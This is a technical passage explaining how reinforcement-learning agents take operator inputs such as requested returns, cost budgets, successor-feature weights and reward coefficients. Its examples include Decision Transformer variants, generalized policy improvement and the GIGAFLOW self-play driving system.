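In later tests, achieved returns matched requested returns less closely than Chen and colleagues had found, even where chance played little part. Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced requests from the returns in each log, leaving out the top and bottom 5 per cent. They rescaled the returns so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest 100, and averaged the gap between the requested and achieved returns. An agent that ignored its request and always scored 50 would have an average gap of 28.6.

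On twelve logs of simulated robots, the Decision Transformer's gap ranged from 7.2 to 37.3. It was above 36 for both HalfCheetah and the four-legged ant when the logs came from a single, moderately skilled policy. An agent that ignored the request could have done better. Such logs probably contain too little variety to teach the network how its behavior should change with the request.

Tanaka and colleagues trace the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each item in the sequence contributes to its prediction. The contributions add up to 1, and in the agent they examined, states took up most of the total and left little for the return-to-go. As a result, the ant hardly reacted as the return-to-go fell. Whatever amount was requested, the return-to-go dropped steadily to well below zero, because the ant kept collecting reward long after it had reached that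 amount.

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer removes the returns-to-go from the main sequence and reintroduces them through two components. One attends only to the returns-to-go, so states cannot draw attention away from them. The other uses the return-to-go at each step to scale and shift the network's internal representation of that step's state and action. Together they reduced the average gap by 44.6 per cent for the simulated robots and 65.5 per cent for Atari. For the ant, on a log of everything an agent experienced while learning, the gap fell from 23.2 to 3.5. For HalfCheetah, on the single-policy log, it fell only from 36.9 to 36.3.

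Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, change the training instead. Their method, Q-Align, adds a second network that estimates the value of actions. During training, Q-Align raises or lowers the requested score by a random amount and compares the actions the policy chooses before and after the change. It penalizes the policy if the estimated value of the action moves in the opposite direction to the request. The second network also trains on actions chosen under raised requests, so that its estimates cover better behaviour than the log's average.

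Yang and Zhang requested returns across the whole range from very poor to expert, and measured the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses. The three types of log come from a moderately skilled policy ("medium"), from everything an agent experienced while reaching that level ("replay"), and from a mixture of moderately skilled and expert behaviour ("mixed").

| Robot and log | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned | Q-Align |
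|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Walker, medium | 30.7 | 18.7 | 6.3 |
| Average over nine logs | 21.4 | 18.6 | 9.0 |

These errors can't be compared with Tanaka and colleagues' gaps, because both the requests and the measure differ. On this scale, an agent that always scored 50 would have an error of about 29. The Decision Transformer's error is close to that on three of the five logs shown. Yang and Zhang report that the earlier agents they tested hardly responded to the request in HalfCheetah, where Chen and colleagues had found an almost perfect match.

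Part of the disagreement may come from the range of requests. When Tanaka and colleagues kept to returns that were common in the HalfCheetah replay log, the Decision Transformer's average gap was only 7.2. Yang and Zhang's requests went up to expert level, which an agent trained on that log is unlikely to reach. An agent that matched every request up to 40 exactly but could never score more than 40 would still have an error of about 27 on Yang and Zhang's scale. A large error can therefore mean either that the agent can't reach the highest returns requested or that it follows requests poorly across the whole range. Only the full plot of requested against achieved returns shows which is the case.

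The same experiments show that an agent's best scores can rise while it gets worse at matching the score requested. QT and QCS, two variants of the Decision Transformer, push the policy towards actions of high estimated value whatever the request. Their best scores averaged about 90 over the nine logs, compared with 76 for the original, but their average errors were 34.2 and 32.8, compared with 21.4. Q-Align had both the highest average score, 95, and the smallest average error.

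Wang and colleagues propose a simpler repair. They observe that consecutive returns-to-go differ only by the reward received in between. In a standard control problem, the states and actions already contain everything the network needs to know about the past, so only the latest return-to-go adds information. Their decoupled version removes the returns-to-go from the sequence, making it a third shorter, and uses the latest one to scale and shift the network's output just before it chooses an action. The average score over nine logs rose by about 10 per cent, and the score for Hopper on its medium log rose from 68.3 to 99.4.

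However, Wang and colleagues measured only how high the agent could score, not whether lower requests produced lower scores. Their design closely resembles the scale-and-shift component of the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, which on its own cut the gap by 41 to 81 per cent on the replay logs, so the decoupled version may well follow its requests better too.

### A second request, for cost

The operator of the robot arm could not tell it to keep clear of a cup. A return-conditioned policy can accept such a request if the log records costs as well as rewards, for example one point for every near-collision. The Constrained Decision Transformer (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) takes two numbers from its operator, a target reward and a cost budget. The program subtracts each reward from the target and each cost from the budget.

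The two numbers can conflict, since a robot may be unable to deliver 12 parcels without any near-collisions. Liu and colleagues add relabelled episodes to the training data so that an agent given an impossible combination behaves safely and earns a lower reward. They reported that a single trained agent could adapt to different budgets in simulation without retraining. They measured the average cost, so an individual episode could still exceed the budget.

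*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the formula for the trained policy to any number of returns at once. The policy then favours actions that led to the whole requested combination. The problem with luck remains. Suppose a detour round the wet floor always does 2 points of damage to the warehouse robot through wear. A short cut across the floor does none unless the robot slips, which happens one time in ten and does 30 points of damage. With a damage budget of 2, the robot takes the detour. With a budget of 0, it takes the short cut, because the only trips in the log with no damage are short cuts. Tightening the budget therefore raises the average damage from 2 points to 3 and the worst case from 2 to 30.

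### An input that stays fixed in use

A policy can also take an input of this kind that its operator never changes. π*0.6 (November 2025), a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. The company trained it with an input based on advantage, which is how much better an action's expected result is than what the policy would normally achieve from the same state.

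During training, a second network estimates how well the robot is doing, and the program labels each recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage. The policy receives this label as part of its input, so it can learn from clumsy actions without learning to imitate them. When the robot is working, the label stays at positive, and the operator changes the task through the written instruction. Setting the label to negative would only request worse-than-usual actions on the same task.

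### How much to collect, but not what counts

Changing the requested return can sometimes serve the same purpose as changing the objective. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a lower requested return tends to produce slower running. Yang and Zhang used this to make their agent run at set speeds, a task it had not trained on. They converted each target speed into a requested return by simple interpolation. The agent's average return on the new task was −142, compared with −765 for the original Decision Transformer (values closer to zero are better). Agents trained on the speed task scored between −274 and −39.

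This worked because speed was already the main part of the reward. No requested score will make HalfCheetah run backwards, except by accident, because training on this reward does not teach the network to associate any score with that behaviour.

Low requests are also ambiguous, since there are usually many more ways to score badly than to score well. A warehouse robot asked for 3 parcels might work slowly all day, or deliver 3 quickly and then drive into a rack. Both would match the request exactly, and which is more likely depends on the log.

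The operator of a return-conditioned agent can therefore choose how much reward the agent should aim for and, with a cost budget, how much cost it may incur. But what counts as a reward or a cost was fixed when the log was labeled. If the robot earns points only at the dock, no requested score will send it to the shelf. To send it there, the operator needs an input that changes the reward itself, such as a weight for each component of the reward.

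## Successor features, which re-weight a fixed list of quantities

An operator can change an agent's objective by setting a weight for each quantity that matters, such as parcels delivered and litter picked up. One way to build an agent that accepts such weights is to have it learn several policies and how much of each quantity each policy will collect. When the weights change, the agent can compute each policy's new value by multiplying these amounts by their weights and adding the results, with no further learning.

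### From visited states to collected quantities

The method grew out of the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a fixed policy, this representation describes a state by how often the agent will visit every other state from there, with later visits discounted. Suppose the warehouse robot makes one lap of the corridor in whichever direction it chooses at the fork. With the same distances and discount factor as before, turning left gives entries of 0.86 for the dock and 0.76 for the shelf, and turning right gives 0.84 and 0.95.

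These entries depend on the corridors and the policy but not on the reward. The value of a turn is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward at that place. If the reward is 1 at the dock and 0.5 at the shelf, turning left is worth 1.24 and turning right 1.32. If the rewards change, the same entries give the new values.

A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for such a list. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replaced the list of states with a list of features, φ, which are quantities that the agent can measure at each step. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

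r = φ·w

The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its own weight and the products are added together. Putting this into the formula for the return gives:

Q = E[φ₀·w + γφ₁·w + γ²φ₂·w + …] = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]·w = ψ·w

E is the average over random outcomes, and the subscripts count time steps. The vector ψ holds the successor features, the expected discounted total of each feature under a given policy. All the information about how the environment responds to that policy is in ψ, and the objective is in w.

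An agent can learn ψ with any algorithm that learns values, because ψ has the same recursive structure as a value. The total from the current step onward equals that step's features plus γ times the total from the next state. The agent learns one total per feature instead of one for the reward.

The operator can set w by hand. If the operator has only examples of the reward, a program can find the weights by linear regression, as *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) describes. In this simple form of reward inference, the program takes a sample of states labelled with their rewards and picks the weights that bring φ·w closest to those labels.

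### Two stored policies at the fork

Suppose the robot has learned two policies, one for delivering parcels and one for picking up litter. Its features are parcels and litter, in that order. For each policy, the robot has stored what it will collect if it makes a given turn and follows that policy from then on:

| Stored policy and turn | ψ | w = (1, 0) | w = (0, 1) | w = (1, −1) | w = (0.5, 0.5) |
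|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel policy, left | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Parcel policy, right | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Litter policy, left | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Litter policy, right | (0, 10) | 0 | 10 | −10 | 5 |

The robot makes the turn with the highest number in the column for its current weights. It goes left when only parcels count and right when only litter counts. With weights of (1, −1), each piece of litter it picks up lowers the reward by as much as a parcel raises it, perhaps because litter clogs the gripper. The robot then goes left, although it never trained on that objective.

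Barreto and colleagues call this rule generalized policy improvement. At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies:

π(s) = the action a that maximizes maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

Here i runs over the stored policies. The robot can switch between them as it goes. If the parcels on the left run out, the litter policy may have the higher value from there, in which case the robot switches to it. The combined policy can therefore do better than every stored policy.

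With weights of (0.5, 0.5), the two turns tie at 5. If we add a third passage straight ahead, with both parcels and litter in it, the parcel policy would collect (9, 0) there and the litter policy (0, 9), so the passage is worth 4.5 under either policy. A robot that picked up both could collect (8, 8) there, worth 8. But neither stored policy does that, so the robot turns left or right and misses the best route.

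### What the guarantees cover

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored policy, from every state and for any weights. The reason is that the agent could always carry on with whichever stored policy looked best a moment ago, and it deviates only for something with at least as high a value. The proof allows for errors in the stored totals. If no estimated value is off by more than ε, the combined policy falls short of the best stored one by at most:

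2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the values can lower the return by up to 2 points. The agent is also prone to act on its errors, since it always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and an overestimate is more likely to be the highest.

Being as good as the best stored policy means little if all of them are poor. A second result therefore compares the combined policy with the best possible one. Suppose that the agent has stored the best policy for each of several training weights wⱼ. Its loss on new weights w is then at most:

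2 / (1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

φₘₐₓ is the greatest length that the feature vector can have in one step, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and a set of training weights. Only the nearest set counts, so an agent that has trained on similar weights should do well.

However, the bound is loose. If the robot handles at most one item per step, φₘₐₓ is 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 from (1, 0), so with γ at 0.99 and no errors, the bound is 141. If the route worth 8 is the best one, the robot loses at most 3. The bound guarantees a loss below 3 only when the training weights are within 0.015 of the new ones. It supports the idea that training on nearby weights helps, but an operator can't use it to predict a score.

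### Changing rewards in four rooms

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated flat with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, and on the way it could pick up 12 objects, which belonged to three classes. Reaching the goal always gave a reward of 1, and each class of object had its own reward between −1 and 1. The researchers started a new task every 20,000 steps by drawing new rewards for the objects, for 250 tasks in a row. The features recorded whether the agent was on an object of each class or at the goal.

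A method that reuses earlier policies at random got about double the average return of ordinary Q-learning, which started afresh on every task. The agent got more than double the return of the random-reuse method. When the researchers switched off generalized policy improvement, the agent still had a head start but ended up level with the random-reuse method, so most of its advantage came from choosing among the stored policies.

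The agent also coped with an imperfect list. In one version it learned its own features from the first 20 tasks and did well. In another, the researchers added features for worthless objects and put random noise in every measurement, and performance declined only gradually. These results don't isolate the effect of changing the weights, though, because the agent kept learning during each task and stored another policy at the end.

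A second experiment tested new objectives more directly. A simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 target points, but it trained on only four of them. The features were based on the tip's distance from each of the 12 points, and the operator selected a target by setting its weight to 1 and the rest to 0. On each trained target, the arm scored close to an agent trained only for that target. As the arm trained on those four, its scores on the other eight also rose.

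None of the arm's four policies had been trained on the eight test targets, but the arm's features included the distance to each one. The experiment therefore tested whether the policies could be recombined to reach other targets already covered by the features. It didn't test a target whose distance was missing from the list.

### Hats and balloons

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, moved the task to a 3D room that the agent saw only through first-person images of 84 by 84 pixels. The room held five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agent picked up an object by touching it, and another of the same type appeared somewhere else. Each episode lasted one minute. Each task assigned a reward to each type of object. For example, "1, −1, 0, 0" rewarded the agent for collecting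 televisions, penalised it for collecting balls, and gave no reward for hats or balloons.

The agent trained on four base tasks, each rewarding one type of object. The rewards from these tasks served as the features, so each entry of ψ is an ordinary value, the return that a stored policy would earn on one of the base tasks. This makes training more stable than learning the features and totals together.

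They then tested the agent on nine unseen tasks with positive, negative or mixed rewards. One version kept its stored policies unchanged and only fitted the four weights to the rewards it observed. Averaged over ten runs, this version reached a good score almost at once, while the comparison agents had to learn a policy for the new task. On some tasks, the comparison agents eventually caught up with or overtook it. A second version, which also learned a specialized policy for each new task, did best on almost all of them.

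Tasks with negative rewards were harder because the agent had seen only positive rewards in training. The version with fixed policies still did well on them, in some cases considerably better than the comparison agents. The other version gradually came to rely on its new specialized policy for these tasks, but kept alternating between the stored policies when all rewards were positive. The stored policies evidently contained most of what the agent needed for collecting things, but less of what it needed for avoiding them.

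The researchers also tested rewards that no setting of the weights could express. They replaced the base tasks with a set in which hats and balloons always had the same reward. Suppose an operator wants hats to be worth 1 and balloons −1. If the two are equally common, the closest fit gives both a weight of 0, and the agent ignores the difference between them. In these tests, scores fell on some tasks, but the effect was generally small.

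An extended bound covers such cases. The loss is at most:

2 / (1 − γ) × (‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε)

Here r is the reward the operator wants, rᵢ is the closest reward the features can express, and the rⱼ are the training rewards. ‖r − rᵢ‖ is the largest difference between r and rᵢ in any one step, so it measures the part of r that the features can't express. The bound grows with this difference, and no choice of stored policies reduces it.

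A complete list of features does not guarantee useful policies. Barreto and colleagues point out that one could reverse the sign of every base reward, so that each task gave a negative reward for collecting one type of object. The features could still express the same range of rewards. But the best policy for every base task would be to stand still, and an agent that had stored only such policies would be no good at collecting anything.

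### Compromises that no stored policy makes

Experiments by Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, include a close counterpart to the missed route worth 8. They trained agents on two tasks. One place gave a reward of 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, written (1, 0). Another gave (0, 1), and a third gave (0.75, 0.75). When the tasks are weighted equally, the first two places are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 0.75. An agent trained on either task alone has no reason to go to the third place.

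The agents that used generalized policy improvement generally missed the compromise in a small grid and when controlling a moving point or a jointed arm, but almost always found it when controlling a four-legged ant. All of these agents received a bonus for varying their actions, and the rule's success depended noticeably on the size of that bonus. The guarantee held in every case, because it requires only that the agent do at least as well as either stored policy, and going to a place worth 0.5 meets that requirement.

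Another method averages the two specialists' values for their own tasks. In the warehouse, the straight passage would get 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9, or 9, against 6 for the left turn and 7 for the right. The robot would correctly go straight ahead, but it would collect only 8, not 9. Averaging is accurate only if the robot can do its best on both tasks at once. In Hunt and colleagues' grid, averaging led the agent to the corner with the two separate rewards, where it could not collect both.

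Hunt and colleagues proposed subtracting a correction for how much the two policies will disagree later on:

Q = b × Q₁ + (1 − b) × Q₂ − C

Here b is the weight on the first task and C is the correction, which would be 1 for the straight passage. If the agent knows C exactly, it can choose the best action for any mixture of the two tasks. In the tests, the corrected agents found the compromise with all the bodies, including those for which generalized policy improvement had failed. But the agent has to learn C for every mixture, which becomes much harder with more than two tasks.

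### Which policies to store

Storing a policy for the compromise can also fill the gap. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, show how to find out which policies are missing. They borrow the concept of a convex coverage set, a collection that contains a best policy for every possible set of weights. They prove that an agent with such a collection behaves optimally for all weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

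For the warehouse robot, their algorithm would run as follows:

1. It trains a policy for each extreme, (1, 0) and (0, 1). These collect (10, 0) and (0, 10).
2. It looks for the weights at which the best stored policy changes, which the researchers call corner weights. Here the only corner is (0.5, 0.5), where both policies are worth 5.
3. It works out how much a new policy could be worth there. Since no policy collects more than 10 of either item, the limit is 10, a possible gain of 5.
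4. It trains a policy for the corner with the largest possible gain. In the warehouse this policy goes straight ahead and collects (8, 8), worth 8.
5. It looks for new corners, now at (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), where a new policy could gain at most 1.2. It trains there too, and stops when no corner offers any gain.

Checking the corners is enough, because the largest shortfall of an incomplete library always occurs at one of them. If the robot finds no better policy at the last two corners, three policies cover every division of weight between parcels and litter. Larger problems may need many more policies, but the search can stop early if a limited shortfall is acceptable.

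Alegre and colleagues tested the algorithm in a game where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Once the algorithm had learned three policies, generalized policy improvement could reproduce all the others in the full set. With a simulated arm and four targets, five policies were enough, while the competing methods hadn't matched that result after three times as many. In another test, the weights changed every 10,000 steps without warning, and the agent always did at least about as well as its competitors.

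Requiring non-negative weights restricts which of an operator's objectives the guarantee covers. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 makes little difference, because doubling them all leaves the best behaviour unchanged. But rescaling can't turn a penalty into a bonus, so the guarantee doesn't cover weights such as (1, −1). To cover them, the designers would have to list the second quantity with its sign reversed, as the submarine game does by counting every step as −1.

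Even with a complete library, the robot's behavior changes in jumps as the weights change. With the three warehouse policies, any parcel weight between 0.2 and 0.8 produces the same route. Just above 0.8, the robot stops collecting litter altogether. Some reasonable compromises are also never chosen, whatever the weights. If another route collected (9, 3), either (10, 0) or (8, 8) would always score higher, so an operator who needs at least 9 parcels and would like some litter as well couldn't get that route by adjusting the weights.

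Fewer policies are enough under stricter assumptions. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) prove that the agent needs only one policy per feature if it can collect each feature without touching the others, actions always have the same outcome, and returns are undiscounted, so that a slow route counts as much as a fast one. They train each policy with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on the rest. This library did poorly when Alegre and colleagues tried it in the four rooms with discounted returns, which they attribute to the discounting.

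### One network instead of a library

A library grows with every policy added, and the agent has to compare all the policies in it at every step. Borsa and colleagues replaced the library with a single network, ψ(s, a, z), which they call universal successor features. The vector z selects a policy, and is usually the set of weights that the policy is best for. The network estimates the totals for each policy it trained on, and interpolates between them to estimate the totals for others.

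The weights now enter twice. The vector z determines which policy the network makes its predictions for, and w determines what those predictions are worth:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

If z equals w, the agent relies entirely on interpolation. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) notes that this amounts to a universal value function, the network that estimates a value for any state and goal. The agent can also try several settings of z and take the action with the highest value under w, which is again generalized policy improvement. According to *State2vec* (2019), setting z to w gives more accurate values, but trying several settings generalizes better to new tasks. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tries several settings, with a new sample of alternative weights at every step.

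For the warehouse robot, a network that interpolated well could supply the missing policy for (0.5, 0.5) without separate training. However, its totals for a z it wasn't trained on are only estimates, and the guarantee is only as good as those estimates. If the network wrongly predicts totals of (9, 9) for some z, the robot will act on that prediction.

*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi, 2026) presents a method intended to make the estimates more reliable. An agent learns its totals by comparing each prediction with a target that contains another of its own predictions. Standard training treats the target as fixed, which can make the estimates swing or diverge with neural networks. The new method accounts for each update's effect on both the prediction and the target.

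Training is proven to converge under certain conditions, but the proof does not show that the resulting totals are correct. In experiments, the method had smaller prediction errors than the standard one and the highest final return in all five test environments. When outcomes were random, averaging the target over several possible next states improved the results further. This averaging requires several outcomes of the same action in the same state, which are easier to get from a simulator than from a fixed log.

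Shrirao and colleagues also use a version of successor features that accepts more kinds of reward. A weight on speed can ask a robot to go faster or slower, but it can't ask for exactly one metre per second, because a weighted sum always favours one extreme. Their agent learns how often each value of the features will occur, with later occurrences discounted, instead of a single total:

Q = Σ ξ(φ) × R(φ)

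Here ξ(φ) is the discounted frequency of a particular combination of features, and R(φ) is any reward the operator assigns to that combination. The operator can, for example, reward a speed of one metre per second and no other speed, but the reward can still depend only on the listed features.

### Readable numbers and a closed list

With successor features, unlike with a requested score, each number has a stated meaning, both in the request and in the agent's prediction. The operator can see from ψ(left) = (10, 0), before the robot moves, that the agent predicts it will deliver parcels and leave the litter. Afterwards, the operator can compare the actual discounted totals with that prediction. A mismatch means the agent's estimates were wrong. If the totals match but the result is unwelcome, either the weights were wrong or the library held nothing better.

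The same list limits what the operator can ask for. If no feature records wet floors, a trip across one and a trip around it can have the same totals, and no weights will make the robot prefer the trip around it. The robot would keep delivering parcels across the wet floor. To add the missing feature, the designers would have to train the agent to predict its total under every stored policy. They would probably need new policies as well, since none of the old ones were trained to avoid wet floors. Alver and Precup found that stored policies can speed up learning when a new reward lies outside the list, but the agent still has to be retrained.

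The method doesn't determine what goes on the list. *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) calls where the features come from one of two fundamental questions that any user of the method has to answer. Designers can write the list by hand, as in the four rooms, or let a network learn it from experience, as forward-backward representations do. A learned list can cover things no designer thought of, but its entries don't have names such as "parcels" and "litter".

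## Simulated drivers that take their reward weights as input

An agent with successor features predicts how much of each quantity it will collect, then applies the operator's weights. A more direct design feeds the weights into the policy and trains it under many different settings, so that it learns how to act under each one. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated traffic in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. GIGAFLOW, the system they built at Apple, trains one driving policy whose inputs include the coefficients of its own reward, such as the penalties for a collision or for running a red light.

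### One network for all the traffic

Training repeats the following loop:

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users on a map and gives each one a route, a body and its own randomly drawn reward coefficients.
2. Every 0.3 seconds, the same network chooses an action for each of them from 12 combinations of forward and sideways changes in acceleration. Its input includes the driver's surroundings, route and coefficients.
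3. The simulator works out each driver's reward using that driver's coefficients.
4. The learning algorithm, PPO, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Every driver's experience goes into the same network.

The policy learns by self-play, driving among copies of itself. The copies behave differently because their reward coefficients differ. Some are cautious, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. A driver observes the size, position and speed of nearby vehicles but not their coefficients, so it has to cope with neighbours that may be reckless.

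The robot arm could learn from a failed push by relabeling it with a new target, but PPO learns only from fresh experience, so the simulated drivers have to try out the various reward weights as they drive. GIGAFLOW compensates by simulating a large amount of driving. It runs 38,400 worlds at once, and a full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run at less than $8,000.

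### What the operator can set

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a similar system they built at the University of Tartu, using a map of their city. The table lists GIGAFLOW's main adjustable settings with the ranges the Tartu group chose, which may differ from Apple's.

| Setting | What it controls | Range in Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Penalty for hitting another road user, higher at speed | 0 to 1 |
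| Off-road | Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 1 |
| Red light | Penalty for crossing a stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | Penalty for harsh acceleration | 0 to 0.01 |
| Lane alignment | Reward for facing along the lane | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centring | Reward for staying near the centre of the lane | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Centre bias | The position that counts as the centre | −0.3 to 0.3 m |
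| Goal radius | How close the driver must get to a waypoint | 1 to 3 m |
| Reversing | Penalty for driving backwards | Not used |

GIGAFLOW's reward also has terms for reaching waypoints, making progress and using up time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of whether the reward penalizes running a stop sign, as Sisask and colleagues also noticed.

The policy also takes a description of its vehicle as input. In GIGAFLOW, vehicles are 0.8 to 7 metres long and 0.8 to 3 metres wide, with top speeds from about 13 to 30 metres per second. Their response to the throttle and steering varies from 0.8 to 1.25 times normal. With everything else fixed, a slender vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn. But *SHRED* (2026), which presents another self-play traffic system, points out that all of GIGAFLOW's road users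 share one model of motion, which means that a GIGAFLOW pedestrian is in effect a very small vehicle.

### Scores on the road

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three driving benchmarks without training it on any of them, and reported that it beat the best earlier specialist on each. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100. On nuPlan, which recreates recorded traffic, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. On Waymax, which also starts from recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed the Waymax collisions themselves and judged the policy at fault in five. In most of the others, another vehicle drove into it or the scenario began with a collision under way.

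The CARLA benchmark penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while the nuPlan benchmark rewards progress and has no red-light penalty. An operator who cared only about the scores would want a lower red-light coefficient for nuPlan than for CARLA.

In a separate long simulation, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The researchers compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. However, they had reduced the random disturbances in the simulated vehicles' motion and set every driver's coefficients to put safety first, whereas human drivers share the road with people who are less cautious.

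The Tartu policies scored only about 30 on the CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW scored 93. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and were trained on at most 630 years of driving. But Sisask and colleagues did measure how driving changes with the coefficients.

### What happens when a coefficient changes

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that lowering the red-light coefficient makes the policy more likely to run red lights, but they don't give a violation rate there. They also describe the effect of the reversing penalty qualitatively, saying that some drivers turn round in several moves while others drive round the block.

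Sisask and colleagues counted events in the last tenth of a training run and compared the counts with three of the settings. Drivers with a low off-road coefficient left the road more often, but above 0.25 the coefficient made no difference. They suggest that once the coefficient is above very low values, a driver has little to gain by hitting the edge of the road. Their reward formula fits this explanation. The penalty for hitting the edge is the coefficient multiplied by (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second, and the reward for each waypoint is 0.25. When the coefficient is above 0.25, the penalty is therefore larger than the reward for a waypoint at any speed.

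Pairs of drivers whose collision coefficients were both below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but had 8 per cent of the collisions. In 49 per cent of collisions, one of the drivers had a coefficient below 0.1, although random draws would put such a driver in only about 19 per cent of pairs. When one driver's coefficient was this low, the other's made little difference. An operator who raises one car's coefficient therefore can't expect it to avoid collisions with reckless neighbours.

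Drivers followed the centre bias much more closely than the two penalties. They kept to the requested distance from the middle of the lane, except near the limit of 0.3 metres, probably because the edge of the road left no room on the right. The bias specifies the behaviour itself. A driver told to keep 0.2 metres to the right earns the most reward by doing so, while a collision coefficient of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular number of collisions.

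### Why doubling a penalty need not halve the violations

A penalty changes a driver's behaviour only when it changes which action earns more. Suppose a driver reaches a red light with a countdown display. Its destination is 20 seconds beyond the light and is worth a reward of 1, which loses 1 per cent of its value for every second of delay. If the driver waits w seconds, its return is 0.99²⁰⁺ʷ. If it runs the light, its return is 0.99²⁰ − C, where C is the red-light coefficient. Running the light therefore pays whenever:

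C < 0.99²⁰ × (1 − 0.99ʷ)

For a wait of 10 seconds, the right-hand side is 0.078. If the remaining waits are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, a driver that always takes the better option behaves as follows:

| Red-light coefficient | Longest wait the driver accepts | Red lights it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 seconds | 88% |
| 0.02 | 2.5 seconds | 75% |
| 0.04 | 5.0 seconds | 50% |
| 0.08 | 10.2 seconds | 0% |
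| 0.16 | 21.7 seconds | 0% |

Doubling the red-light coefficient from 0.02 to 0.04 removes a third of the violations. Doubling it again to 0.08 removes the rest, and the last doubling has no effect. The value needed to eliminate violations depends on the other coefficients. If the operator also doubles the reward for arriving, a driver with a red-light coefficient of 0.08 goes back to running half the red lights.

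Whether a driver runs a red light also depends on the environment. At a light with 30 seconds left, running it earns more reward than waiting for any coefficient below 0.21, so even the driver with 0.16 would go. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights in training to 10 seconds, so that a driver with a high coefficient would never gain by running one. They report that their drivers also wait at the much longer lights in the benchmarks. Those drivers have no countdown, and presumably carry over what they learned at short lights. Their waiting at long lights would then depend on the training conditions as well as the coefficient.

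### A penalty for the wrong event

Sometimes raising a coefficient can't produce the behaviour an operator wants, because the reward term doesn't measure that behaviour. Sisask and colleagues set every reward coefficient to its maximum for the benchmark tests, but their policy still committed many red-light violations. In about 84 per cent of the 110 they examined, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, which counted as a violation in CARLA but not in training. In the other 16 per cent, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and went round the end of the stop line. The training penalty applied only to crossing the line, so this manoeuvre went unpenalised at any setting.

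Their system also had no penalty for failing to stop at a stop sign, so an operator had no coefficient to raise. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

### Predicting the effect of a setting

An operator who wants a given rate of violations has to find the right coefficients by testing. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which presents a benchmark for driving policies, notes that once such a network is trained, the design work shifts from shaping the reward to searching over its coefficients. GIGAFLOW's value network helps little with this search because it outputs one number for the whole return, so a low value could mean a likely collision or a slow route.

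Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several separate rewards, can provide more detail. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) deals with weights that change over time. Its "conditioned network" outputs a separate value for each objective, given the current weights. A driving policy of this kind could estimate its expected penalties for collisions and for running red lights separately at each setting of the weights, although the estimates might be wrong.

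*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) also keeps a value for each objective. Its method, envelope Q-learning, updates these values using the convex envelope of the trade-offs found so far (the outcomes that are best for at least one set of weights). The paper includes a proof that repeating the ideal form of this update leads to a stable solution. With either method, a separate value for red lights would still not account for a car that drives round the stop line.

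### Coachable agents in video games

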